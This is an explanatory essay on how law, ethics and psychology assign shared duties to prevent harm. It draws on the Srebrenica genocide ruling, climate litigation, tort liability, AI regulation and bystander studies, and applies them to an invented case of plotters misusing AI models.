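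Erskine concedes that states can use coalitions as cover for bypassing the UN. In March 2003, the White House published a list of 49 members of the coalition supporting a possible invasion of Iraq, and Costa Rica objected to being on it. Erskine wants explicit guidelines on when a coalition is necessary, and insists that states also build better permanent bodies. Similarly, the three strangers should try to free the man, but their city still needs safe buildings and an ambulance service.

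### Who should intervene, and where?

If twenty states each have a duty to help start a coalition, they can all wait for another to act first. James Pattison compares four ways of assigning the duty to intervene and argues that, for now, it should fall on whichever intervener would be most effective. He thinks a well-designed international institution would be better, but people in danger can't wait for states to create one. He finds special ties to the victims a weaker basis for choosing a state, since several states may have such ties, or none may have strong enough ones.

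Pattison's rule has the advantage of picking out one state from a group, provided that people can roughly agree on the likely results. The largest army won't always be the most effective choice, particularly if the local population distrusts it. But the rule may repeatedly select the same few capable states, and they may eventually refuse because they feel they have done enough, as Italy did. Other states could reduce this risk by paying for the operation or accepting refugees. Miller's distinction between the doctor who treats an accident victim and the driver who pays is also useful here.

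States also have to choose between crises, so they are accused of selectivity. Critics ask why NATO acted in Kosovo when nobody stopped the killing in Rwanda, or why states protected Kurds in Iraq but not in Turkey. Defenders of intervention usually reply that different cases need different responses. Intervening against Russia in Chechnya, for instance, would very probably have failed. They add that helping in one place isn't wrong just because a state doesn't help everywhere.

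These replies are fair, but they don't excuse a state that could have done more good in the crisis it ignored. Suppose one intervention has a 10% chance of saving 50,000 people, and another has a 60% chance of saving 20,000. The first would save 5,000 lives on average and the second 12,000. If the costs and risks are similar and the state chooses the first because of an oil contract, the critics are right. A state should also consider what others are doing, because its help may achieve more in a neglected crisis. Relief supplies and refuge often save many lives at less risk than military action.

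### A state that tolerates dangerous AI development

Suppose the open-weight developer is based in a third state, whose government knows that the company publishes powerful models without testing them but does not intervene. The order of duties in the responsibility to protect fits this case well. The host state should act first, because it can inspect the company and order it to delay a release. If the state lacks the expertise, other states should offer to train its inspectors or test the models with them. If it has the expertise but doesn't want to burden a successful company, other states should press it to act.

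A single state may be unable to influence the host, but several important customers could do so together by agreeing to buy software only from companies that test their models. Erskine's argument implies that each of them would then have a duty to help bring about the agreement. Pattison's rule would give the leading role to the state most likely to persuade the host, which may well be a close ally that has said little in public. If these states condemned a rival's careless companies while overlooking their own, the charge of selectivity would be justified.

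The case for military coercion against genocide doesn't extend to AI misuse. Outsiders who intervene against a genocide can often point to people who have already died and to leaders who have called for more killing. Those who attacked a country over its AI companies would be relying on an estimate of what unknown people might do with a model, and experts can disagree widely about such estimates. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a closer precedent than the interventions in Kosovo or Libya, because the leaders of the invasion claimed to be removing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

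An attack to stop careless AI development would also have a different purpose. The responsibility to protect allows outsiders to override a government that has failed to protect its own people from atrocities. A government that tolerates careless AI development may still protect its people from atrocities, and outsiders would mainly be protecting themselves, so they would have to justify the attack as self-defence. If the responsibility to protect covered such attacks, any state that feared a rival's technology could claim a humanitarian reason for bombing it.

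Force might not work anyway. Destroying a data centre could delay the next model, but it wouldn't recall one that thousands of people had already downloaded. The United States and China both have leading AI developers and permanent seats on the Security Council, so either could veto a resolution authorising force against it. Both also have nuclear weapons, and a war between them could kill far more people than the attack it was meant to prevent.

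Sanctions and limits on chip exports are less dangerous, so they are easier to justify if persuasion fails. They can still hurt people who have no say in their government's policy, and they may lead the host state to rely on its own suppliers and listen less to everyone else. States should ask whether such measures are likely to change the host's behaviour and whether something milder would do.

Other states needn't wait for the developer's host state to change its mind. In the invented case, the two states where the four plotters live can tell suppliers what to look for, prepare their hospitals and compare their old tips about the group. If the evidence is good enough, they can also arrest the plotters.

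## What does the law ask of parties who could each have helped to prevent a harm?

Suppose the four plotters succeed, and the victims' families want a court to also hold responsible the companies and states that missed the warnings. None of those companies or states wanted the attack, and perhaps none could have prevented it alone. The best-known ruling on this kind of problem concerns a state that stood by during a genocide.

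### Serbia and Srebrenica

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing the town of Srebrenica. Serbia had close political, military and financial links with these forces. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states. The ICJ (2007) decided that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide, even though it had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it.

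A duty of result, such as a builder's duty to deliver a finished house, requires success. A duty of conduct requires proper efforts, so a doctor who treats a patient with care has fulfilled hers even if the patient dies. The Court classed the prevention of genocide as a duty of conduct because no state can be certain of stopping a genocide. A state must use all means reasonably available to it.

Any state that can help to restrain a genocide, even slightly, has a duty to do so, but some states owe much more than others. The Court looked first at a state's capacity to influence the likely killers, which depends on its distance from the events, its links with the people involved, and what international law permits it to do. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb forces than any other party to the Convention.

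Serbia said that it had been powerless. The Court doubted this, and added that a state can't show it did nothing wrong by proving that its best efforts would have failed. Such a claim is hard to prove, and several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. The rule would not oblige Dr Slice to cut alone, which is hardly a reasonable way to help her patient, but it would probably oblige her to call Dr Patch.

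The Court also required much less knowledge for a failure to prevent genocide than for complicity. An accomplice gives help while fully aware of what the killers intend, and nobody had shown that Serbia's leaders knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. For a failure to prevent, it is enough that a state knew, or should have known, of a serious danger of genocide. During the massacre, the European Union's negotiator had gone to Belgrade to tell President Slobodan Milošević of his concern. According to an American general, Milošević later said he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander "not to do this", but Milošević denied saying so. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records that the judges found Serbia in breach of its duty to prevent genocide by twelve votes to three.

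The Court said it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, and it did not decide whether states have a general duty to prevent other people's crimes. A state that ignored its tip about the four plotters would not have broken the Convention unless they were planning genocide. But the Court's approach would suit any treaty on the misuse of AI, because it requires something of every state and the most from those with the most influence.

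### Why Serbia paid no compensation

Having found a breach, the Court had to decide what Serbia owed. A state must normally repair the damage its wrongful act caused, so the Court had to return to the question it had just put aside, whether the genocide would have happened anyway. The judges could award compensation only if they were sufficiently certain that proper efforts by Serbia would have averted the genocide, and they weren't. Bosnia received a formal declaration that Serbia had broken its duty, but no money for that breach.

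The Court's reasoning is consistent, since a person can do wrong without causing any damage. But it creates a difficulty when several parties fail together. Suppose two states could have stopped a massacre only by acting together, and neither tried. Both have broken their duty, even though each can argue that its own efforts would have changed nothing while the other stayed idle. Under the Court's test, however, the same argument means that neither owes compensation.

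The test also makes compensation all or nothing. Serbia would owe compensation for all the damage if its best efforts would almost certainly have prevented the genocide, but nothing if they had a 40% chance of doing so. Courts in some countries compensate people for losing a chance, which here would mean 40% of the damage. That seems fairer, but a judge would have to estimate a probability that nobody can measure.

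The Court also held in 2007 that a state had to act as soon as it learned of a serious risk of genocide, but could be held responsible only if genocide actually followed. This looked even stranger, because if two governments ignored identical warnings and genocide followed in only one case, the other government would have broken no duty.

On November 19, 2026, the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017 and had also failed to prevent genocide by civilians acting alongside its forces. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the judgment as recognising that a state may breach its duty to prevent genocide when there is a serious risk of it. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that a state may not wait passively until a genocide is complete. A duty that can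 be breached once there is a serious risk is also better for AI, because otherwise a government that let companies publish dangerous models untested would have done nothing wrong if, by luck, no harm followed.

Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court ordered Myanmar to pay compensation for damage it cannot undo, and left the amount to a later phase. Since Myanmar committed genocide, the order doesn't show that a state would have to pay for merely failing to prevent genocide.

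### A small share of climate change

One way around the problem of causation is to go to court before the harm occurs and ask for an order to act. The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, did this over climate change. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

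The Dutch government had argued that the country's emissions were a tiny part of the world's total, and that cutting them would barely affect the climate. The judges replied that every country could say the same, so accepting the defence would let each avoid its part by pointing to the others. They based the duty to cut emissions on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and held that the state had to do its part whether or not other countries did theirs.

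They also reasoned that no cut in emissions is negligible, because every tonne uses up some of the amount the world can still emit before warming becomes dangerous. That argument doesn't carry over to every AI safeguard. A plotter whom one model refuses may get the same help from another, whereas a tonne that the Netherlands doesn't emit stays out of the air unless someone else emits it instead. The first argument carries over better, since a state that hosts one of ten careless developers shouldn't be able to excuse itself by pointing to the other nine.

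The judges could order a specific emissions cut because international climate reports and conferences had long used a range of 25% to 40% for developed countries. The court chose the lowest figure in that range. There is no agreed equivalent for preventing AI misuse, so a judge who wanted to enforce a state's share would first have to invent a figure.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. It said that states have a duty under customary law, which binds them whether or not they have signed a climate treaty, to prevent significant harm to the climate system. They must act with due diligence, meaning the care that a responsible government would take in the circumstances. Richer and more capable states have to do more. States must also cooperate in good faith, because uncoordinated efforts may not achieve enough.

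The opinion's treatment of private companies is especially relevant to AI. A state is not automatically responsible for their emissions, but it can breach its own duty by failing to regulate them. By analogy, a government would be responsible for failing to supervise a reckless developer, even though it didn't publish the model itself. The analogy has only persuasive legal force, because the Court was discussing environmental harm and advisory opinions are not binding.

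The Court was more flexible on causation than people might have expected after the Srebrenica judgment. It still required a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrong and the damage, but it held that an injured state may bring a claim against one polluter among many, and that scientific evidence may show how much a particular state contributed. Investigators would probably find it harder to work out how much each party contributed to a single poisoning, where there is no measure equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

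### Several states, one injury

Sometimes several states break their duties and contribute to a single injury that cannot be divided among those states. Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, argue that existing rules hardly deal with this, although such cases are common in environmental disasters, joint military operations and cooperation to stop migrants. They propose that states or international organisations share responsibility when they commit one or more wrongful acts that contribute to an indivisible injury. One possible consequence is joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the whole loss from any of them.

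Scholars proposed these principles, and states have not agreed to them. Nollkaemper and colleagues acknowledge that some of their interpretations of existing law are new. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), a critical reply, argues that the principles complicate matters further.

The proposals would help most when each state clearly contributed to the harm. Suppose one state sold the plotters' supplier a restricted chemical without a licence, and another let the plotters carry it across the border. Both contributed, and a victim wouldn't have to work out which state caused which part of the poisoning. But a 2019 text of the principles defines contribution as a causal relationship between conduct and injury. A state that did nothing could still deny that it had contributed if its help might not have been enough to prevent the harm. So the principles may not have brought Bosnia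 compensation either.

Even a generous rule on shared responsibility is of limited use if victims can't bring all the responsible states before a court. The ICJ can judge a state only if that state has consented. When Bosnia began its case, Serbia and Montenegro formed one country. They separated in 2006, and the Court held that Montenegro was no longer a party because it had not continued the old state's legal identity and did not consent to being sued. Bosnia still argued that the two were jointly and severally liable, but the Court addressed its judgment to Serbia alone. Nollkaemper's *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility* describes a growing gap between legal principles that allow for shared responsibility and international courts that are poorly suited to apply them.

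### What every state must already do about weapons

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. Treaties bind only the states that join them, but the Council used its power to bind every UN member. It gave them three main tasks:

1. They must not support non-state actors who try to make, acquire or use these weapons.
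2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such people to make, possess or use the weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does.
3. They must control the materials needed, for example by keeping records, guarding stores, policing borders and licensing exports.

The resolution combines the two kinds of duty. Passing a law is a duty of result, and anyone can check whether a state has done so by reading its statutes. Enforcing the law effectively is closer to a duty of conduct, because a plot may succeed even in a state with excellent police.

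If the four plotters are making a chemical or biological weapon, both of the states where they live should already have laws that allow their arrest. Neither state can excuse itself by saying that the other should have acted first. The resolution is less helpful against the open-weight developer. It covers technology as well as materials, but only technology that is covered by weapons treaties and similar arrangements or is on states' control lists. It doesn't mention AI models, so whether it covers a particular model depends largely on what each government lists. It also doesn't cover cyberattacks.

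A committee of the Security Council reviews states' reports and helps match states that need assistance with those that offer it. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032. The committee can't fine a government or try it for having weak laws, although the Council could impose sanctions.

### Negligence and the crimes of others

Families who want compensation from a company would normally sue in a national court. They could claim that the company was negligent, which means that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their loss.

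The first element is difficult because common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, don't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. They make exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person a patient seriously threatens. A family could argue that the hosted developer was in a similar position once an employee had read the plotters' conversation. The developer would reply that it isn't a therapist and that the four had named no particular victim.

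If a duty exists, a company can't escape it by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at stake. They infer that voluntary AI standards may already have legal force, since a judge can use them to decide what was reasonable. It might still be unreasonable to demand a safeguard that is too expensive for one company to adopt alone, but reading flagged accounts is more like buying the receiver, which a single owner could afford.

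Causation is the next obstacle. A court usually asks whether the loss would have occurred but for the defendant's carelessness, and the hosted developer could answer that the plotters had another model. Judges have relaxed this test to avoid absurd results. If two careless people start separate fires, and either fire alone would have burned down a house, American courts generally hold both liable. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who was hit in the eye. The injured man couldn't prove whose pellet hit him, so California's Supreme Court made each of the two liable unless that hunter could show the pellet wasn't his.

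These cases would help the families if two developers had carelessly answered the plotters' questions and nobody could tell whose answer they had used. They would not help against a company that took reasonable care, even if many other companies were careless. The families would also have to show that the crime was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Kierans and colleagues point out that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and think AI companies should bear similar responsibility. The comparison is strongest for a developer that lets someone steal a dangerous model, because guarding it was clearly the developer's job.

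### Who pays when others can't?

When several parties are liable for one injury, courts divide the damages in two main ways. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full amount from any one party, and a party that has paid more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others.

Suppose the families suffer losses of $100 million. A court finds three companies negligent and divides responsibility among them and the plotters, who have no money. The open-weight developer has only $5 million.

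| Party | Share of responsibility | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four plotters | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Open-weight developer | 25% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cloud provider | 15% | $15 million | $57 million |
| Supplier of materials | 10% | $10 million | $38 million |
| Families receive | | $30 million | $100 million |

The last column assumes that the two solvent companies split the remaining $95 million in proportion to their responsibility, 15 to 10. If the supplier later went bankrupt too, the cloud provider would owe all $95 million.

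Joint and several liability thus makes solvent defendants cover the shares of those who can't pay. Many American states have limited the rule because it can seem harsh to charge a company 57% of the damage when it bears 15% of the responsibility. Under several liability, however, the families, who did nothing wrong, would lose $70 million. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law, includes a rule for a situation that closely resembles misuse. If a company is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional crime, it must also cover the criminal's share. Without such a rule, a company could argue that murderers are far guiltier than it is, and most of the damages would be owed by people who will never pay.

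### Suppliers after *Twitter v. Taamneh*

Instead of alleging negligence, the families could claim that a company aided and abetted the plotters. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court made such claims very hard to win. An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a US anti-terrorism law because the group used their services to recruit and raise money.

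The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted for the sake of argument that the companies knew terrorists were using their services. But the companies had treated these users like everyone else and had no special connection with the attack. A company aids and abets a crime only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it to help it succeed. Failing to remove bad customers isn't enough, unless the company has an independent duty to remove them.

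The Court has since applied similar reasoning to other businesses. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico claimed that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to its drug cartels. The judges unanimously dismissed the claim because knowing that some dealers break the law and doing little about it doesn't amount to helping them. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026), the Court held that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it keeps serving them when it knows they infringe.

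Under these rulings, the cloud provider and the open-weight developer in the invented case would very probably defeat a claim of aiding and abetting, because both offered the same product to everyone and knew nothing about the plot. The hosted developer would be more likely to be held liable if an employee had read the conversation and knowingly let the model keep helping. The Court also suggested in *Taamneh* that selling sufficiently dangerous goods to a terrorist group might count as aiding a foreseeable attack. A model that gives expert help with weapons could conceivably count as such goods, though an ordinary chatbot would not.

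None of these decisions prevents claims for negligence or defective products. In May 2025, for instance, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. That case concerned harm to a user. Strangers attacked by a user would find it harder to show that the company owed them a duty and caused their injuries.

### Making the whole industry pay

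Victims who win a lawsuit can't collect more money than the company has. Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A developer that could cause damage on that scale has little financial reason to worry about losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it, because the victims would bear them.

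Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its estimated risk, based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American insurers already belong to funds that pay policyholders when a member fails. The nuclear industry provides another precedent. After a serious accident at one American reactor, the operators of all the others must contribute up to a fixed limit.

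Suppose a developer causes $200 billion of damage and can pay only $50 billion. Three competitors must pay the other $150 billion, and one of them owes 20% of that, or $30 billion. If the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, this competitor faces an expected loss of $300 million a year from someone else's carelessness. It could therefore justify spending up to $150 million a year on measures that cut the chance to 0.5%, such as sharing a filter or paying for audits. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices for this reason, and suggests exempting those agreements from competition law.

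The main objection is moral hazard, a version of Cohen's worry about shirking. A developer might take more risks if it knew that its competitors would pay for its disasters. Friedman's simplest answer is to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own money, so that it would still lose everything, as it would today. He also points out that the hazard already exists, with the public bearing the costs the company can't cover, and that competitors are better placed than the public to notice recklessness and object to it.

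This answers the objection fairly well, but two other problems seem more serious. First, computing power and revenue measure a company's size, and a careful company may be as big as a reckless one, so its safeguards would reduce its bill only if the formula counted them. Second, careful firms may end up insuring the rival that worries them most without being able to influence, inspect or expel it, especially if it is abroad, publishes its models for free and has few assets that a court could seize.

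The scheme also depends on a court finding the first company liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If the families can't prove duty or causation, there is no unpaid judgment for the others to share. Some legislators have instead proposed limiting developers' liability. Illinois bill SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for very large disasters if they had published safety reports and didn't cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

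### What regulators can enforce in December 2026

Regulators can penalise a developer for skipping a required step without waiting for a disaster or proving who caused it, much as the police can fine a driver for speeding even if she hits nobody. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have created duties of this kind that cover parts of misuse prevention.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties of the largest developers | Who enforces them | Maximum fine |
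|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, prevent theft, report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
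| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawal would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

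California's law lets each developer decide most of what goes in its safety framework. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computation. Once such a company publishes its framework, the attorney general can penalise the company for not following it. If the hosted developer's framework included its promise to read flagged accounts within a day, California could hold it to that promise. This may discourage companies from making precise promises, and a $1 million fine is trivial for a company of that size. President Trump also ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, so developers can't be sure how long the California and New York laws will last.

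Victims can't sue under any of these three laws. They will have somewhat better prospects under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective software, so a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes because a third party's act contributed to the damage. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether a model that helps a poisoner is "defective".

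The most useful thing anyone in the invented case could do is warn the police, but the rules on this are uneven. In the EU, a shop that sells ingredients for explosives must report a suspicious order within 24 hours. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens lives. That duty covers many cloud services, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot. California requires a developer to report some incidents within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but misuse counts as an incident only if harm has already occurred. American federal law allows an online service to disclose a customer's messages in an emergency and generally leaves the decision to the company. An employee in California who read the four plotters' conversation in time to stop them might therefore have no clear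 legal duty to call anyone.

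## Does a duty bind when nobody can enforce it?

Most people would say that an employee who reads the four plotters' conversation ought to call the police, whether or not the law requires it. Suppose she and her managers do nothing, and no court or regulator can punish them. A sceptic might say that they never had a duty, and that people had only hoped the company would behave well. It matters whether the sceptic is right, because companies and governments made three large promises about AI in late 2026 without announcing a penalty for breaking any of them.

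### What others may exact

The sceptic can appeal to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a duty is something others may exact from a person, as a creditor exacts a debt. Mill thought that when we call an act wrong, we imply that whoever did it ought to be punished in some way.

But Mill counted public disapproval and a guilty conscience as punishments too, and he was writing about what others may rightly do, not what they are able to do. A borrower who moves to a country without courts still owes the money. Likewise, the company keeps its duty even if nobody has power over it. Under Mill's test, the company would have no duty only if nobody could fairly reproach it for failing to act, which is hard to believe if people there knew about a plan to kill thousands.

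The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also separated duty from compulsion. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he observed that a man who hands his money to a gunman is obliged to do so but has no obligation to. A conscript has an obligation to report for service even if he is sure the authorities will never find him. Hart thought people have social obligations when they share a rule, insist on it, and criticise anyone who breaks it. By that standard, AI companies probably have an obligation not to knowingly help a poisoner. It is less clear that they have an obligation to warn each other, since they rarely criticise a competitor for keeping quiet.

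### Whom can the victims complain to?

Onora O'Neill raises a harder problem than enforcement, which is who has the duty. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), she compares rights to be left alone with rights to goods and services. Everyone has a duty not to assault a woman, so if somebody does, she knows who violated her right, even in a country without police. But if she receives no maternity care, she may not know whom to complain to, because nobody has decided which doctor, hospital or ministry should have provided it. O'Neill concludes that there is no right to a service until an institution assigns the task of providing it.

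The plotters' victims clearly have a right not to be poisoned by the four. Protection from the four is a service, however, and on O'Neill's view the victims have a right to it only from parties that already have the task of providing it. Their families could say that the police failed them, but could accuse the cloud provider of violating the victims' rights only if somebody had made it responsible for stopping such customers. The provider may still have had an obligation, because O'Neill accepts that people have imperfect obligations, though she denies that anyone has a right to have them fulfilled.

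The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagrees in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004). He discusses the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which, according to newspapers, dozens of neighbours watched without helping. Her attacker broke a perfect duty, and Sen thinks the neighbours broke an imperfect one, although nobody had settled which of them should shout, run downstairs or phone the police. Anyone in their position must at least seriously consider what they could reasonably do to help. Sen also thinks some rights are badly suited to legal enforcement. If a husband makes all of a family's decisions, his wife can rightly demand an equal say, but criticising him will probably do more good than involving the police.

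(The newspapers were wrong about the neighbours. Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins showed in 2007 that the evidence doesn't support the story of 38 people watching the murder. Sen's argument needs only one neighbour who understood what was happening and ignored it.)

O'Neill and Sen agree that an unassigned duty is a real duty, but they disagree about whether the people it should protect can claim that protection as a right. On Sen's account, the families could ask every company in the case whether it had considered what it could do, and a company with no answer would have wronged them. O'Neill worries that declaring such rights gives people false comfort, because someone told she has a right to be safe from AI may not notice that no institution has been assigned to protect her.

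O'Neill's warning is useful, especially for readers of declarations. But if nobody can claim protection before an institution exists, it is hard to explain why the public may demand that governments create one. Joel Feinberg had suggested a compromise in 1970, that people in great need have a claim even when they can't yet say against whom, and that politicians should treat such claims as rights in the making.

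### Explaining, complaining and blaming

People can hold a company to account without being able to compel it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, but also a parliament, a professional body or an audience of customers.

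Having to explain its decisions can change what a company does, because some decisions are embarrassing to defend in public. Companies listed in London, for example, must follow the UK's corporate governance code or explain why they haven't. But a company can write a bland explanation and repeat it every year. The hosted developer could say that it reviews flagged accounts "in line with available resources". A forum that knows the subject would then ask how many accounts are waiting for review and how long the oldest case has waited.

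A complaint is more specific, since the person making it identifies a failure and asks a particular party to answer for it. More than fifty governments run contact points that hear complaints about multinational companies under guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but can't order a company to do anything. Complaints work best when somebody clearly has standing to make them, such as a company that relied on a competitor's promise to share warnings. The families of people who die in an attack also have standing, but they learn about the failure too late to prevent the attack.

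When people blame a company, it can lose customers and staff, and the victims learn that others recognise the wrong done to them. But people can blame a company only for what they know about. A developer that reports 40 cases of attempted misuse may get worse headlines than one that looks for none and reports none. Critics who want companies to be open should blame those that stay silent at least as much as those that report bad news.

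None of this works on a company that doesn't care what anyone thinks. Most companies do care, because they need to hire engineers, sell to banks and raise money. An anonymous group that modifies open-weight models probably has much less to lose.

### From an imperfect duty to a perfect one

An institution can turn an imperfect duty into a perfect one by deciding who must act, what they must do, by when, and who they must answer to. For example, seafarers have long had a duty to help people in distress, but the nearest ship may not know about them, and two ships may each leave the rescue to the other. Under a search and rescue convention adopted in 1979, states have divided the seas into regions, each with a state responsible for coordinating rescues. Someone on a sinking boat still cannot force that state to act, but it is clear which state should.

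Assigning the task to one state can also give the others an excuse not to act. On October 11, 2013, a boat carrying more than 400 people from Libya was sinking in Malta's search and rescue region. Passengers phoned the Italian authorities, who told them to call Malta, although an Italian navy ship was about an hour away. More than 200 people died. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Italy had failed to protect their right to life by not responding promptly. The committee can't force a state to follow its findings, but the survivors who complained got a public judgement on what Italy should have done.

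Companies could assign warnings about misuse in a similar way. The hosted developer, the open-weight developer and the cloud provider might agree that one of them keeps a person on duty each week. Whoever suspects a plot calls that person, who must decide within two hours whether to tell the police. If she doesn't confirm receiving the warning, the caller phones the police directly. This rule matters most, because without it a company could do what Italy did and refer the caller to somebody else. The agreement would need no court, and it would make clear whose failure it was if nobody called.

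### Do bystanders help?

Psychologists have studied whether people help when no one compels them to and others could help instead. Reports of Genovese's murder led John Darley and Bibb Latané to suspect that a crowd makes each person less likely to act. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they put each student alone in a room to discuss college life with others over an intercom. One speaker, actually a recording, began to choke and plead for help, as if having a seizure. The researchers varied how many others the student believed were listening.

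| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students tested | Sought help before the seizure ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané concluded that responsibility had become diffuse, with each student feeling less of it because others could act too.

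Richard Philpot and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Would I Be Helped?* (2019). They watched security-camera footage of 219 arguments and assaults in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander tried to help, and usually several did, for instance by calming the aggressor, pulling him away or comforting the victim. Someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

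The two results are compatible, because Darley and Latané measured whether each person helped, while Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone did. Suppose five real listeners had each had a 31% chance of seeking help, regardless of what the others did. The chance that at least one would have done so is:

1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84, or 84%.

If two listeners each independently had a 62% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 86%. So the victim would have been about as likely to get help with one, two or five listeners, although each listener was much less likely to act in the group of five.

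This calculation fails if people can see each other doing nothing. In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reported it. If students in groups of three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups, but this happened in only 38%. Each student saw the others sitting calmly and apparently decided that the smoke was harmless.

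A street fight is obvious to everyone nearby, which may explain why so many people stepped in. A 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of others does less to discourage helping when an emergency is plainly dangerous. The plotters' preparations are less obvious, like the smoke. The supplier notices an odd order, sees that nobody else has raised the alarm, and concludes that the order must be innocent. The cloud provider reasons the same way about the payment card. Each company's silence then reassures the others, though none of them has investigated.

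### Groups that must reach a threshold

One phone call can stop a plot, but some safeguards require many parties to contribute. Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied this problem in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma* (2008), using a game about climate change. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint fund, and everyone then saw what the others had given. If the fund reached €120, the students kept what they had left. If it didn't, they faced a fixed risk of losing all of it. A fair share was €20, which would leave each student with €20.

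| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Average payoff if nobody contributes | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, the students were better off keeping their money. At 90% they had good reason to contribute, but half the groups still failed to reach the target. Those groups came close, but they gained nothing from the money they had put in. Some students seem to have waited for others to make up the difference.

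Non-binding announcements can help in this kind of game. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) ran a version in which some students started with more money than others. Two of ten unequal groups reached the target without announcements, and six of ten did when members could say what they intended to give. The announcements helped the richer and poorer students settle on how to divide the cost.

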